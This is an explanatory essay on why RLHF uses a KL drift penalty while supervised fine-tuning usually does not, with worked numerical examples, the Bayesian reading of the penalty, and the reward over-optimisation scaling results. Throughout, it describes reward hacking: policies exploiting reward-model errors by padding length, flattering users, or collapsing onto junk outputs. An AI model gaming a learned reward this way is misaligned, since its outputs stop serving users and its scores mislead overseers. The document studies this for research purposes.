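# Does supervised fine-tuning need a penalty for drifting from the initial model, and why does reinforcement learning need one more?

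## The two kinds of fine-tuning and the penalty for drift

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general language model to a purpose, such as answering questions or summarising articles. Developers do it in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example outputs and train the model to give them high probability. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model generates its own outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. When the scores come from human judgements, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

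RLHF usually includes a drift penalty, a term in the training objective that grows as the model moves away from the model it started as. SFT usually has no such term. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used both methods to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then trained a second network, the reward model, on human rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. They report a drift penalty only for this last step.

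### A model as a distribution over outputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole output y is the product of these:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs. In RL this distribution is called a "policy", and π will stand for the policy being trained. There are too many possible outputs to list, so any quantity that depends on the whole distribution has to be estimated from samples. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write continuations 24 tokens long, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ different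 continuations of a single prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The SFT loss for an example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example's output:

loss(x, y) = −log π(y | x)

The loss is 1.39 if the model gives the output a probability of 0.25, 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and zero at a probability of 1. Because the probability is a product over tokens, the loss is a sum over tokens, and each training step adjusts the network's parameters to make every token of the example a little more likely. Developers use the same loss in pretraining, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but in supervised fine-tuning they leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

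The loss depends only on the probabilities of the example outputs. Probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of an example lowers that of other outputs to the same prompt, but the loss doesn't depend on which ones. It also has no term for prompts outside the dataset, although the model uses the same parameters to respond to them. As a result, the model can lose old abilities, which is called forgetting.

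For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes through the demonstrations. The loss on held-out examples began to rise after the first pass, but they continued because human ratings and reward-model scores kept improving.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

People find it hard to put a consistent number on the quality of a text and easier to say which of two texts is better. A reward model turns such comparisons into numbers. It is a network, usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score r(x, y). For a pair in which a labeller preferred output y₁ to output y₂, the training loss is

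−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which treats σ of the difference in scores as the probability that a person prefers the first item. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. To get more comparisons from each prompt, they asked labellers to rank four to nine outputs at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

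The reward model's score is a learned reward, a rough estimate of the true reward that the developers care about. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some groups of labellers predicted another group's choices about 70% of the time.

RL fine-tuning then looks for a policy with a high expected reward, meaning the average score over outputs that the policy itself generates. The standard tool is the policy gradient. The trainer samples outputs from the current policy, scores each one, and changes the parameters in the direction

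average over samples of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log probability of y fastest. An SFT step follows this direction for a given example, with a weight of one. A policy-gradient step instead uses outputs sampled from the policy and weights each by its score. In practice, trainers subtract a baseline from the scores, such as their average. If three samples score 2, 1 and 0, their weights become +1, 0 and −1, so the update pushes the probability of the first output up and that of the third down, while the second contributes nothing. The trainer then draws new samples from the updated policy. Data sampled from the current version of the model being trained is called on-policy data.

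In mathematics or programming, the score can come from a check, such as a unit test or a comparison with the known answer, instead of a reward model. A score of this kind is called a verifiable reward.

Both the InstructGPT team and Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. PPO measures that movement from the policy's own recent version, whereas a drift penalty measures it from the initial model, so many small steps under PPO can still add up to a large departure from that model. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million sampled outputs, enough for many such steps, using reward models trained on at most 60,000 human judgements.

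### Measuring drift

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance.

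Take a prompt with only two possible outputs, A and B. The initial model, which is the frozen copy of the model as it stood before the training stage began, gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. After some training the policy gives each of them 0.5. Then

KL(policy‖initial) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

KL(initial‖policy) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

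The gap between the two orders widens when one of the distributions all but excludes an output:

| Initial model (A, B) | Policy (A, B) | KL(policy‖initial) | KL(initial‖policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9999, 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

In the second row, the policy has started producing an output that the initial model almost never produced, and KL(policy‖initial) is large. In the third row, the policy has almost stopped producing B, which the initial model produced half the time, but KL(policy‖initial) is still small. It could not exceed 0.69 here even if the policy dropped B completely, whereas KL(initial‖policy) would grow without limit as the probability of B approached zero. KL(policy‖initial) therefore mostly penalizes new behaviour, while KL(initial‖policy) mostly penalizes the loss of old behaviour.

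RLHF uses the first order, which Lambert calls the reverse KL in *Regularization*. It is practical partly because it is an average over the policy's own outputs, which RL already generates. To estimate it, the trainer takes an output the policy has just sampled, subtracts the initial model's log probability for each token from the policy's, and adds up the differences. In the two-output example, each sampled A contributes log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59 and each sampled B contributes +1.61. A single sample can therefore be negative, but the average over many samples approaches 0.51. In 2020, John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described estimators that vary less between samples. Lambert adds in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that practitioners monitor this number throughout a run, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

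SFT also minimises a KL divergence. Lambert shows that its loss equals KL(data‖policy) plus a constant, so it measures how far the policy is from the examples. The initial model does not appear in this loss. A drift penalty would add a second term, with a coefficient that later sections write as λ.

### The penalised objective

With the penalty included, RL fine-tuning maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy‖initial model)

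The coefficient β sets how much the expected reward must rise to justify a given amount of drift. With β = 0.1, a change that adds one nat of divergence is worth making only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used this value for summarising news articles, and 0.03 for summarising Reddit posts. They had scaled their reward to have a standard deviation of 1 on the initial model's outputs, so at β = 0.1 a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation was enough to offset one nat of divergence.

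Ziegler and colleagues also give a formula for the policy that maximises the penalised objective. It multiplies the initial model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the two-output example, the initial model chose B 10% of the time. If B scores one point more than A, the best policy chooses B 11% of the time with β = 10, 23% with β = 1, and 99.96% with β = 0.1. A large β keeps the policy close to the initial model, while a small one lets a modest difference in score override nearly all of the initial model's preferences. Some recent training on verifiable rewards sets β to 0, which removes the penalty. For any positive β, an output to which the initial model gave zero probability stays at zero.

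Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, since the reward model was trained on the initial model's outputs. It also acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for varied outputs. In their style tasks, it was part of the task itself, because they asked labellers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty for coherence and relevance. When they removed the penalty and trained against an automatic sentiment classifier, the model wrote near-gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". In another run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward but preserved the pull towards natural language. The penalty kept the text coherent, but the model learned to write sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate very low.

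The initial model depends on the stage. For SFT it is the pretrained model or, when someone further trains a finished assistant, the chat model. For RL it is usually the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues started SFT from GPT-3, then started RL from the resulting model and measured drift from it. Lambert notes that an earlier RL checkpoint sometimes takes the SFT model's place. Because the usual RLHF penalty measures drift from the SFT model, it does nothing to undo or limit the changes that SFT has already made.

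### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, adapted it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while paying for departures from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs, froze one copy, and tuned another by RL to follow rules of composition that they knew to be incomplete. Their objective was expected reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy, so that c did the work of β. The share of excessively repeated notes fell from 63% to almost nothing. A network that they trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average log probability of −3.65, equivalent to about 1 in 38, which is chance level among the 38 available actions. Ziegler and colleagues brought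 the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, with rewards learned from human choices. They found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each update:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted 15, the error is 0.5, which is capped at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that rate, β would double in about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 nats for positive sentiment. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats averages about 0.4 nats per token.

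### The question

Supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning update the same kind of network in closely related ways, but developers usually penalise drift from the initial model only in RL. The common explanation is that RL gives the policy a much stronger incentive to exploit errors in a learned reward. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. On this account, supervised fine-tuning does not need the penalty because training on fixed examples creates no comparable incentive.

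## What each method aims at when nothing holds it back

The common explanation starts from the premise that the RL objective favours the highest-scoring output, while the SFT objective favours matching the examples. We can test this premise by working out the best policy under each objective, leaving until later whether training would reach it. A model with only three possible answers to a prompt is enough to show the difference.

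| Answer | Initial probability | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.300 | 1 | 1 |
| Dull | 0.699 | 0 | 0 |
| Junk | 0.001 | 3 | −2 |

The reward model scores the good and dull answers correctly but scores the junk answer far too high. The initial model gives the junk answer only once in a thousand samples, so at first the expected learned reward (0.303) is close to the expected true reward (0.298).

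### The best policy under supervised fine-tuning

Let d(y) be the share of the training examples for this prompt that give answer y. The SFT loss equals KL(data‖policy) plus a constant, so it is lowest when π(y) = d(y) for every answer. If 80% of the examples give the good answer and 20% give the dull one, the policy with the lowest loss gives them in the same proportions, and its loss is 0.50. A policy that always gave the good answer would get more true reward, but its SFT loss would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to a fifth of the examples.

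If every demonstration gives the good answer, the policy that minimizes the SFT loss gives it every time, because any probability on the junk answer would reduce the probability of the good one. If labellers make mistakes and 1% of the demonstrations are junk, that policy gives the junk answer 1% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.97. SFT therefore reproduces a mistake at about the rate it occurs in the data.

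The optimum under SFT need not be varied, though. If the data contain only one demonstration for a prompt, the best policy gives that output a probability of 1. SFT is protected in this case because a person wrote the output, not because the policy matches a distribution.

### The best policy under RL without a penalty

The expected reward is an average of the scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, and it equals that score only if all the weight is on that score. In the example, the policy that maximizes expected learned reward therefore gives the junk answer every time, which has a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of −2. If several outputs tie for the highest score, any split of probability among them is equally good, but every other output still gets zero probability.

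The result is the same regardless of the size of the mistake or the rarity of the junk answer. The optimum would not change if the junk answer's learned reward were 1.01 instead of 3, or if its initial probability were one in a billion.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome distribution collapse and distinguish it from errors in the reward. If the reward model correctly scored the junk answer at −2, the best policy would give the good answer every time, which would be much better but still a collapse onto one output. Korbak and colleagues argue that developers wouldn't want this from a language model even if that output were the best one. In practice, collapse makes text less fluent, less varied and more repetitive, and they cite reports of it in translation, summarisation, story generation, video captioning,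 dialogue and code generation.

In a forum post adapted from the paper, Korbak gave the example of a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 for any other text. Many ordinary sentences earn the full reward, so the model could have kept its outputs varied. Instead, it settled on a few and repeated "Paris" as often as it could. The theoretical optimum therefore slightly understates the problem, since training can narrow the outputs even when the objective allows variety.

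### The best policy with the penalty

With π₀ for the initial model, the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalised optimum is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

The proof takes only a few lines. First write both parts of the penalised objective as one sum over outputs:

expected reward − β KL(π‖π₀) = β Σ π(y) [ r(y)/β − log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Then move r(y)/β inside the logarithm:

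= β Σ π(y) log( π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / π(y) )

The numerator is Z times π\*(y), so this becomes

= β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The trainer can't change Z, which depends only on the initial model, the reward and β. The remaining KL divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating RL for agents, gives a version of this proof and notes that the result was already well known.

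Applied to the three answers, the formula gives the following policies. Rounding makes one row add up to slightly more than 1.

| β | Good | Dull | Junk | Learned reward | True reward | KL(policy‖initial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.413 | 0.583 | 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.531 | 0.456 | 0.013 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
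| 0.7 | 0.619 | 0.345 | 0.036 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.004 | 0.905 | 2.81 | −1.72 | 6.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.91 |

The learned reward keeps rising as β falls. The true reward rises at first, because most of the early gain comes from replacing dull answers with good ones, and peaks at a β of about 0.7. Below that, the harm from more frequent junk answers outweighs the benefit of more good ones. The same rise and fall often appears in experiments with real reward models.

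The change is abrupt because β is in an exponent. The initial model gives the good answer 300 times as often as the junk answer, but the junk answer scores two points more, so the formula multiplies the junk answer's frequency relative to the good answer by e^(2/β). That factor is 7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.5 and 2,981 at β = 0.25. The two answers become equally common at a β of about 0.35. If the junk answer had started out a thousand times rarer, β would have had to fall only to about 0.16 to make them equally common.

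The penalty also holds back good changes. At β = 1, a policy that always gave the good answer would have an expected reward of 1 and a penalty of 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The untrained model's total is higher, at 0.30. This happens because the penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, not on whether the change is an improvement or an exploit.

### How a rare mistake grows during training

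An optimum only describes where an objective points. The way training responds to a rare junk answer also differs between the methods. Imagine the simplest possible version of the model, with one adjustable number per answer, where a higher number means a higher probability. The average policy-gradient update to each number is

π(y) × ( r(y) − average reward )

For SFT the corresponding update is

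d(y) − π(y)

The table shows both updates for the initial model and for a later policy that gives the good answer 98% of the time and each of the others 1%. All the SFT demonstrations are good.

| Method | Policy | Good | Dull | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | Initial | +0.209 | −0.212 | +0.003 |
| RL | Later | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.020 |
| SFT | Initial | +0.700 | −0.699 | −0.001 |
| SFT | Later | +0.020 | −0.010 | −0.010 |

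At first, RL mostly promotes the good answer. It barely changes the junk answer, which almost never appears in the samples. Once nearly all the outputs are good, the average reward is about 1, so the good answer no longer scores above average, but the junk answer still does by about two points. RL then makes the good answer less likely and the junk answer more likely. Each increase makes the junk answer appear more often in the next batch, which leads to a larger increase. When half the outputs are junk and half are good, the junk answer's update is +0.5, about 185 times its initial size.

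SFT has no such loop. Its data set is fixed, so a change in what the model produces doesn't change what it trains on. The update shrinks as the policy approaches the examples and reaches zero when the two match. (A developer who repeatedly trains on the model's own highest-scoring outputs brings the loop back, even with the SFT loss.)

The loop can start only if the policy produces the junk answer at least once. At an initial rate of one in a thousand, a batch of 100 samples has a 10% chance of containing it and a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A run of two million samples, the number Ziegler and colleagues used, would contain it about 2,000 times even if training never made it more likely. At an initial rate of one in a billion, the same run would have about a 0.2% chance of containing it. A real run may therefore miss the reward model's worst mistakes and stop well short of the unpenalised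 optimum. This protection is unreliable in a large network, where outputs share parameters. Reinforcing a mildly repetitive text can make a more repetitive one likely enough to appear, and training can then reinforce that.

Poor exploration therefore doesn't cause collapse. In the forum discussion, Korbak argued that it might make collapse worse, but that good exploration wouldn't prevent it, because the optimal policy itself is collapsed. When the reward contains a mistake like the one in the example, good exploration does harm by finding the mistake sooner.

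Runaway growth also depends on the form of the update, and some ways of learning from rewards other than the ordinary policy gradient avoid it. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* describes a setting in which each completion can receive only a finite amount of reinforcement. In its example, the completion "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. The policy settles on a mixture of the two and never converges on "wedding" alone, even with unlimited exploration. Training in effect adds each reward to the initial log probability, which gives the same policy as the penalised formula with β = 1.

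The drift penalty stops the loop in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues point out that the penalised objective is equivalent to ordinary RL with a changed reward:

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The penalty lowers an answer's score more as the answer becomes more common than it was under the initial model. At β = 0.5, the junk answer starts with a score of 3. By the time it has grown from 0.1% to 12.2% of outputs, a more than hundredfold increase, the penalty has lowered its score by 2.40, to 0.60. The good and dull answers also score 0.60 at that point, so no answer scores above the average and the updates stop.

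### The penalised objective as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is better understood as part of the problem's definition than as a restraint on RL. The formula for π\* has the form of Bayes' rule, which updates a belief on evidence by multiplying each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescaling. The initial model is the prior, and e^(r/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

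The three answers show the correspondence. Only differences between rewards matter, so we can subtract 3 from each learned reward to make the highest zero. The good, dull and junk answers then have rewards of −2, −3 and 0. With β = 1, their likelihoods are 0.135, 0.050 and 1. Multiplying by the initial probabilities gives 0.0406, 0.0348 and 0.0010, and rescaling gives 0.531, 0.456 and 0.013, the same policy as before. The junk answer's likelihood is about seven times the good answer's, but its initial probability was so low that its final probability is only about 1%.

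In this reading, β controls how much the evidence counts. Halving β squares each likelihood, as though the same evidence had arrived twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to use language models safely as predictors, interprets the penalty the same way. A strong penalty produces a modest update, while an extremely weak one makes the model treat the observation as absolute truth.

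For Korbak and colleagues, the practical benefit is that a developer can choose a target distribution first and then a way to approximate it. The target needn't come from an exponential. If a dialogue system must never curse, the developer can assign zero probability to every output that contains a curse and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. The developer can then train a model towards that target, or generate text from the original model and discard any output that contains a curse. A bad result could come from a poor target or a poor approximation, which need different fixes.

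They go further and suggest that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. RL degenerates without the divergence term, while generative distributional control gets results comparable with those of penalised RL. That method minimises a KL divergence from a target distribution but is not equivalent to RL. They conclude that penalised RL succeeds because it minimises divergence, not because it maximises reward.

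SFT and penalised RL both bring a policy close to a target distribution. In SFT the target comes from the examples, while in penalised RL it comes from the initial model, reweighted by the reward. Only RL without a penalty targets the top-scoring outputs alone. On this view, SFT lacks the usual penalty because it already has a distribution to match.

The argument shows convincingly what the penalty does to the objective, but not that the resulting target is good. At β = 0.25, the exact Bayesian answer in the example is a model that produces junk 90% of the time. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model is only a proxy and that a language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why the reward in one set of RLHF experiments rose roughly in line with the square root of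 the KL divergence.

### Whether staying close is only a stopgap

Readers of Korbak's forum post disagreed about whether collapse is a fault. One commenter argued that a model should usually choose the output that looks best given its beliefs, so a policy with no randomness is often the right goal. A developer who wants ten different attempts at a problem can build that into the reward by scoring each attempt on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. The commenter thought that staying close to the distribution of web text would be an odd way to get variety, and that it is better to work out what one actually cares about and optimise that. They described closeness to the original distribution as more of a hack, but a useful one for now because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

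Another reader complained that the paper never showed why collapse onto the best output, rather than a bad one, would be harmful. Korbak and colleagues briefly address this, accepting that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output. But they note that a model that keeps a full distribution also keeps a measure of its own uncertainty. They add that the most likely output is often poor, and that methods that use the whole distribution, such as sampling several solutions and comparing their answers, can do much better. These are good reasons to want a distribution, but they don't show that the initial model's distribution is the right one to stay near.

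Korbak defended that choice in his replies. He suggested that web text contains human knowledge, reasoning and values, so a model of it may already be roughly aligned with what people want and need only a small adjustment. The reward model would then have to be accurate only on text similar to web text, which is much easier than being accurate everywhere. A perfect reward model may be unrealistic, and a Bayesian shouldn't trust an imperfect one blindly. He thought the remaining disagreement was partly philosophical. Closeness to the original distribution may matter only as a means to an end if someone wants a decision-maker that acts in the world, but it may matter in itself to someone who wants a source of knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

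Another participant gave a more practical defence, arguing that the objection depends on people eventually being able to give good feedback even on difficult tasks, such as getting a model to tell the truth. Anyone who doubts this has a strong reason to stay close to existing data, because that limits the damage from bad feedback. The participant preferred to use RLHF to select part of what a predictive model already represents, which the Bayesian reading allows and unrestricted optimisation does not.

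The three-answer example gives some support to each side. With the junk answer's score corrected to −2, RL without a penalty reaches a true reward of 1.00, the highest possible, and adding a penalty with β = 0.7 would lower it to 0.64. With the faulty score, no β raises the true reward above about 0.55, so correcting the reward helps more than tuning the penalty. But a developer can correct only the mistakes that someone has found, and while this one remains, removing the penalty lowers the true reward to −2.

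Staying close to the initial model may not require an explicit penalty. One commenter expected that, as long as training changes the policy only a little, any reasonable way of limiting the change would work, including well-tuned PPO with no separate penalty. Korbak found this plausible, but regarded early stopping and PPO's own limits on each update as implicit KL penalties. *Conditioning Predictive Models* similarly reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy reaches a chosen divergence from the initial model.

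## When the learned reward rises and the true reward falls

The three-answer example assumed that the reward model makes a mistake. The common explanation holds only if real reward models make such mistakes and training finds them. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this failure from ordinary overfitting. A model that overfits does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task. A policy that over-optimises does get better at earning a high learned reward, but that reward no longer tracks what people want. Testing the policy on new prompts doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model scores the answers.

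### Unfamiliar outputs and misleading features

A reward model may score an output wrongly because its training data contained nothing similar. That data usually compares outputs from the initial model or similar models, so the score for a very different text is an extrapolation. A reward model may also score ordinary outputs wrongly because it relies on a feature that only correlates with quality. If longer answers tend to be more informative, for example, it can learn to reward length, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

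Exploiting a misleading feature can take much less drift than producing a bizarre output. Suppose that 30% of the initial model's replies flatter the user and that the reward model overrates flattery. A policy that flatters in 90% of its replies, and otherwise writes as before, has drifted by only 0.79 nats. Raising a bizarre output from 0.1% of replies to 90% would take 5.89 nats. The same drift penalty therefore discourages the bizarre output far more than the flattery.

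Both kinds of error appear in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. InstructGPT later used the same method, including its drift penalty in the RL stage. The researchers asked people to improve existing summaries, then compared other people's preferences with the reward model's scores. When the improved summary was longer than the original, people preferred it 89% of the time, and the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored it higher equally often. When the improved summary was shorter, people preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time.

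Length didn't account for all the gains from training, though. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that people still rated the trained model's summaries of news articles above the human-written reference summaries after the researchers controlled for length.

The team also tested deliberately bad summaries. For posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, they added "What should I do?" to the end of the reference summaries. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered version higher 66% of the time, and the larger one did so about a quarter of the time. But the larger model did worse when a post's title was compared with the same title written twice. It scored the repeated title higher 42% of the time, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

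When Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy too far against one of their reward models, its summaries became long, poor and full of odd mannerisms, although they still conveyed the gist of each post. The evidence from their ordinary RL policy is less clear. The larger reward model agreed with individual labellers on 70% of pairs of summaries from a supervised model, but on only 62% of pairs from the RL policy. Agreement among labellers fell by about as much, from 71% to 60%, so the summaries may simply have become harder to tell apart.

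### How one comparison can mislead a reward model

People compare some outputs far more often than others. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a problem with three options to show how this can ruin a reward model. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, while options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, option 1 wins 73% of its comparisons against either of the others. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between options 1 and 2, but only one between options 1 and 3.

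That single comparison has a 27% chance of going to option 3. If it does, it adds this term to the reward model's loss:

−log σ(r₃ − r₁)

The term is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.007 when option 3 leads by five points, and it keeps shrinking as the lead grows. No other comparison involves option 3, so nothing in the data stops its score from rising. If training keeps reducing the loss towards its minimum, option 3's lead grows without limit. A policy that maximises the learned reward then always chooses option 3 and earns a true reward of 0.

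Stopping the reward model's training early would help. Zhu and colleagues prove that after one training step from equal scores, the options rank by their wins minus their losses. If option 1 wins 731 and loses 269 of its comparisons with option 2, and loses its only comparison with option 3, the totals are +461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and +1 for option 3. Option 1 is well ahead after the first step, and option 3 overtakes it only with further training. This may be why reward models often predict new comparisons less well after more than one pass through the data.

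Their remedy is to blend each label with the reward model's current prediction after every pass through the data. In their neural-network experiments, the prediction had a weight of 0.7. If two options are compared only once, the label starts at 1, meaning a certain win. If the scores have hardly moved, the prediction is about 0.5, and the label falls to 0.65 after one pass, 0.55 after two and 0.51 after three, so the reward model soon treats the comparison as a tie. With suitable step sizes, the scores of frequently compared options move before their labels get close to 0.5, so the reward model still learns the difference between them.

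Zhu and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter policies against ordinary and smoothed reward models, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Policies trained against the ordinary models began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept rising for those trained against the smoothed ones.

They call poor handling of unbalanced data the root cause of over-optimisation, though they accept that bias may also contribute. "Root cause" looks too strong, because the true reward also fell in the best-known experiment on over-optimisation, where the better output won every comparison and so an unlucky label could never have put a worse output ahead.

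### The gold reward model experiment

To observe that fall, researchers have to measure the true reward repeatedly during training, which is expensive if people do the judging. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as the better one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

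They then optimised policies against each proxy and tracked both scores. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters, and all started from SFT on the InstructGPT demonstrations. To make scores comparable, they shifted them so that the initial policy's average was zero, and scaled the gold score to a variance of 1.

They optimised in two ways. One was RL with PPO and no drift penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n involves no training, but the outputs it keeps follow a different distribution from the initial policy's, with a divergence of

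KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the initial one. Choosing outputs by a flawed score is therefore enough to cause over-optimisation, even without RL or any change to the network.

Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

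best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they fade. Both depend on the method and the proxy. This β is not the coefficient of the drift penalty. The values in the calculations below are invented to show how the formulas work.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score reaches its peak of 1 at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 samples. At 16 nats the gain is gone, though getting there would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

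For RL, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 4.06, which is a KL divergence of 16.4 nats, and the gold score there is 1.01.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
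| 64 | 8 | out of reach | 0.64 |
| 144 | 12 | out of reach | −0.25 |

In the real experiments, as in the invented values, RL needed far more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, and RL reached a somewhat higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither reward, and a small, well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

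The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold score well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right very close to the initial policy, where its slope is infinite. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were harder to exploit. Under RL, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell steadily as they grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a modest change in β shifts the peak substantially. In the invented example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 16 to 55 nats and raises the gold score there from 1.01 to 1.48.

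More comparisons helped too. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. In one test, random guessing would have given a loss of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes through the same comparisons gave 0.684, and a single pass through 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

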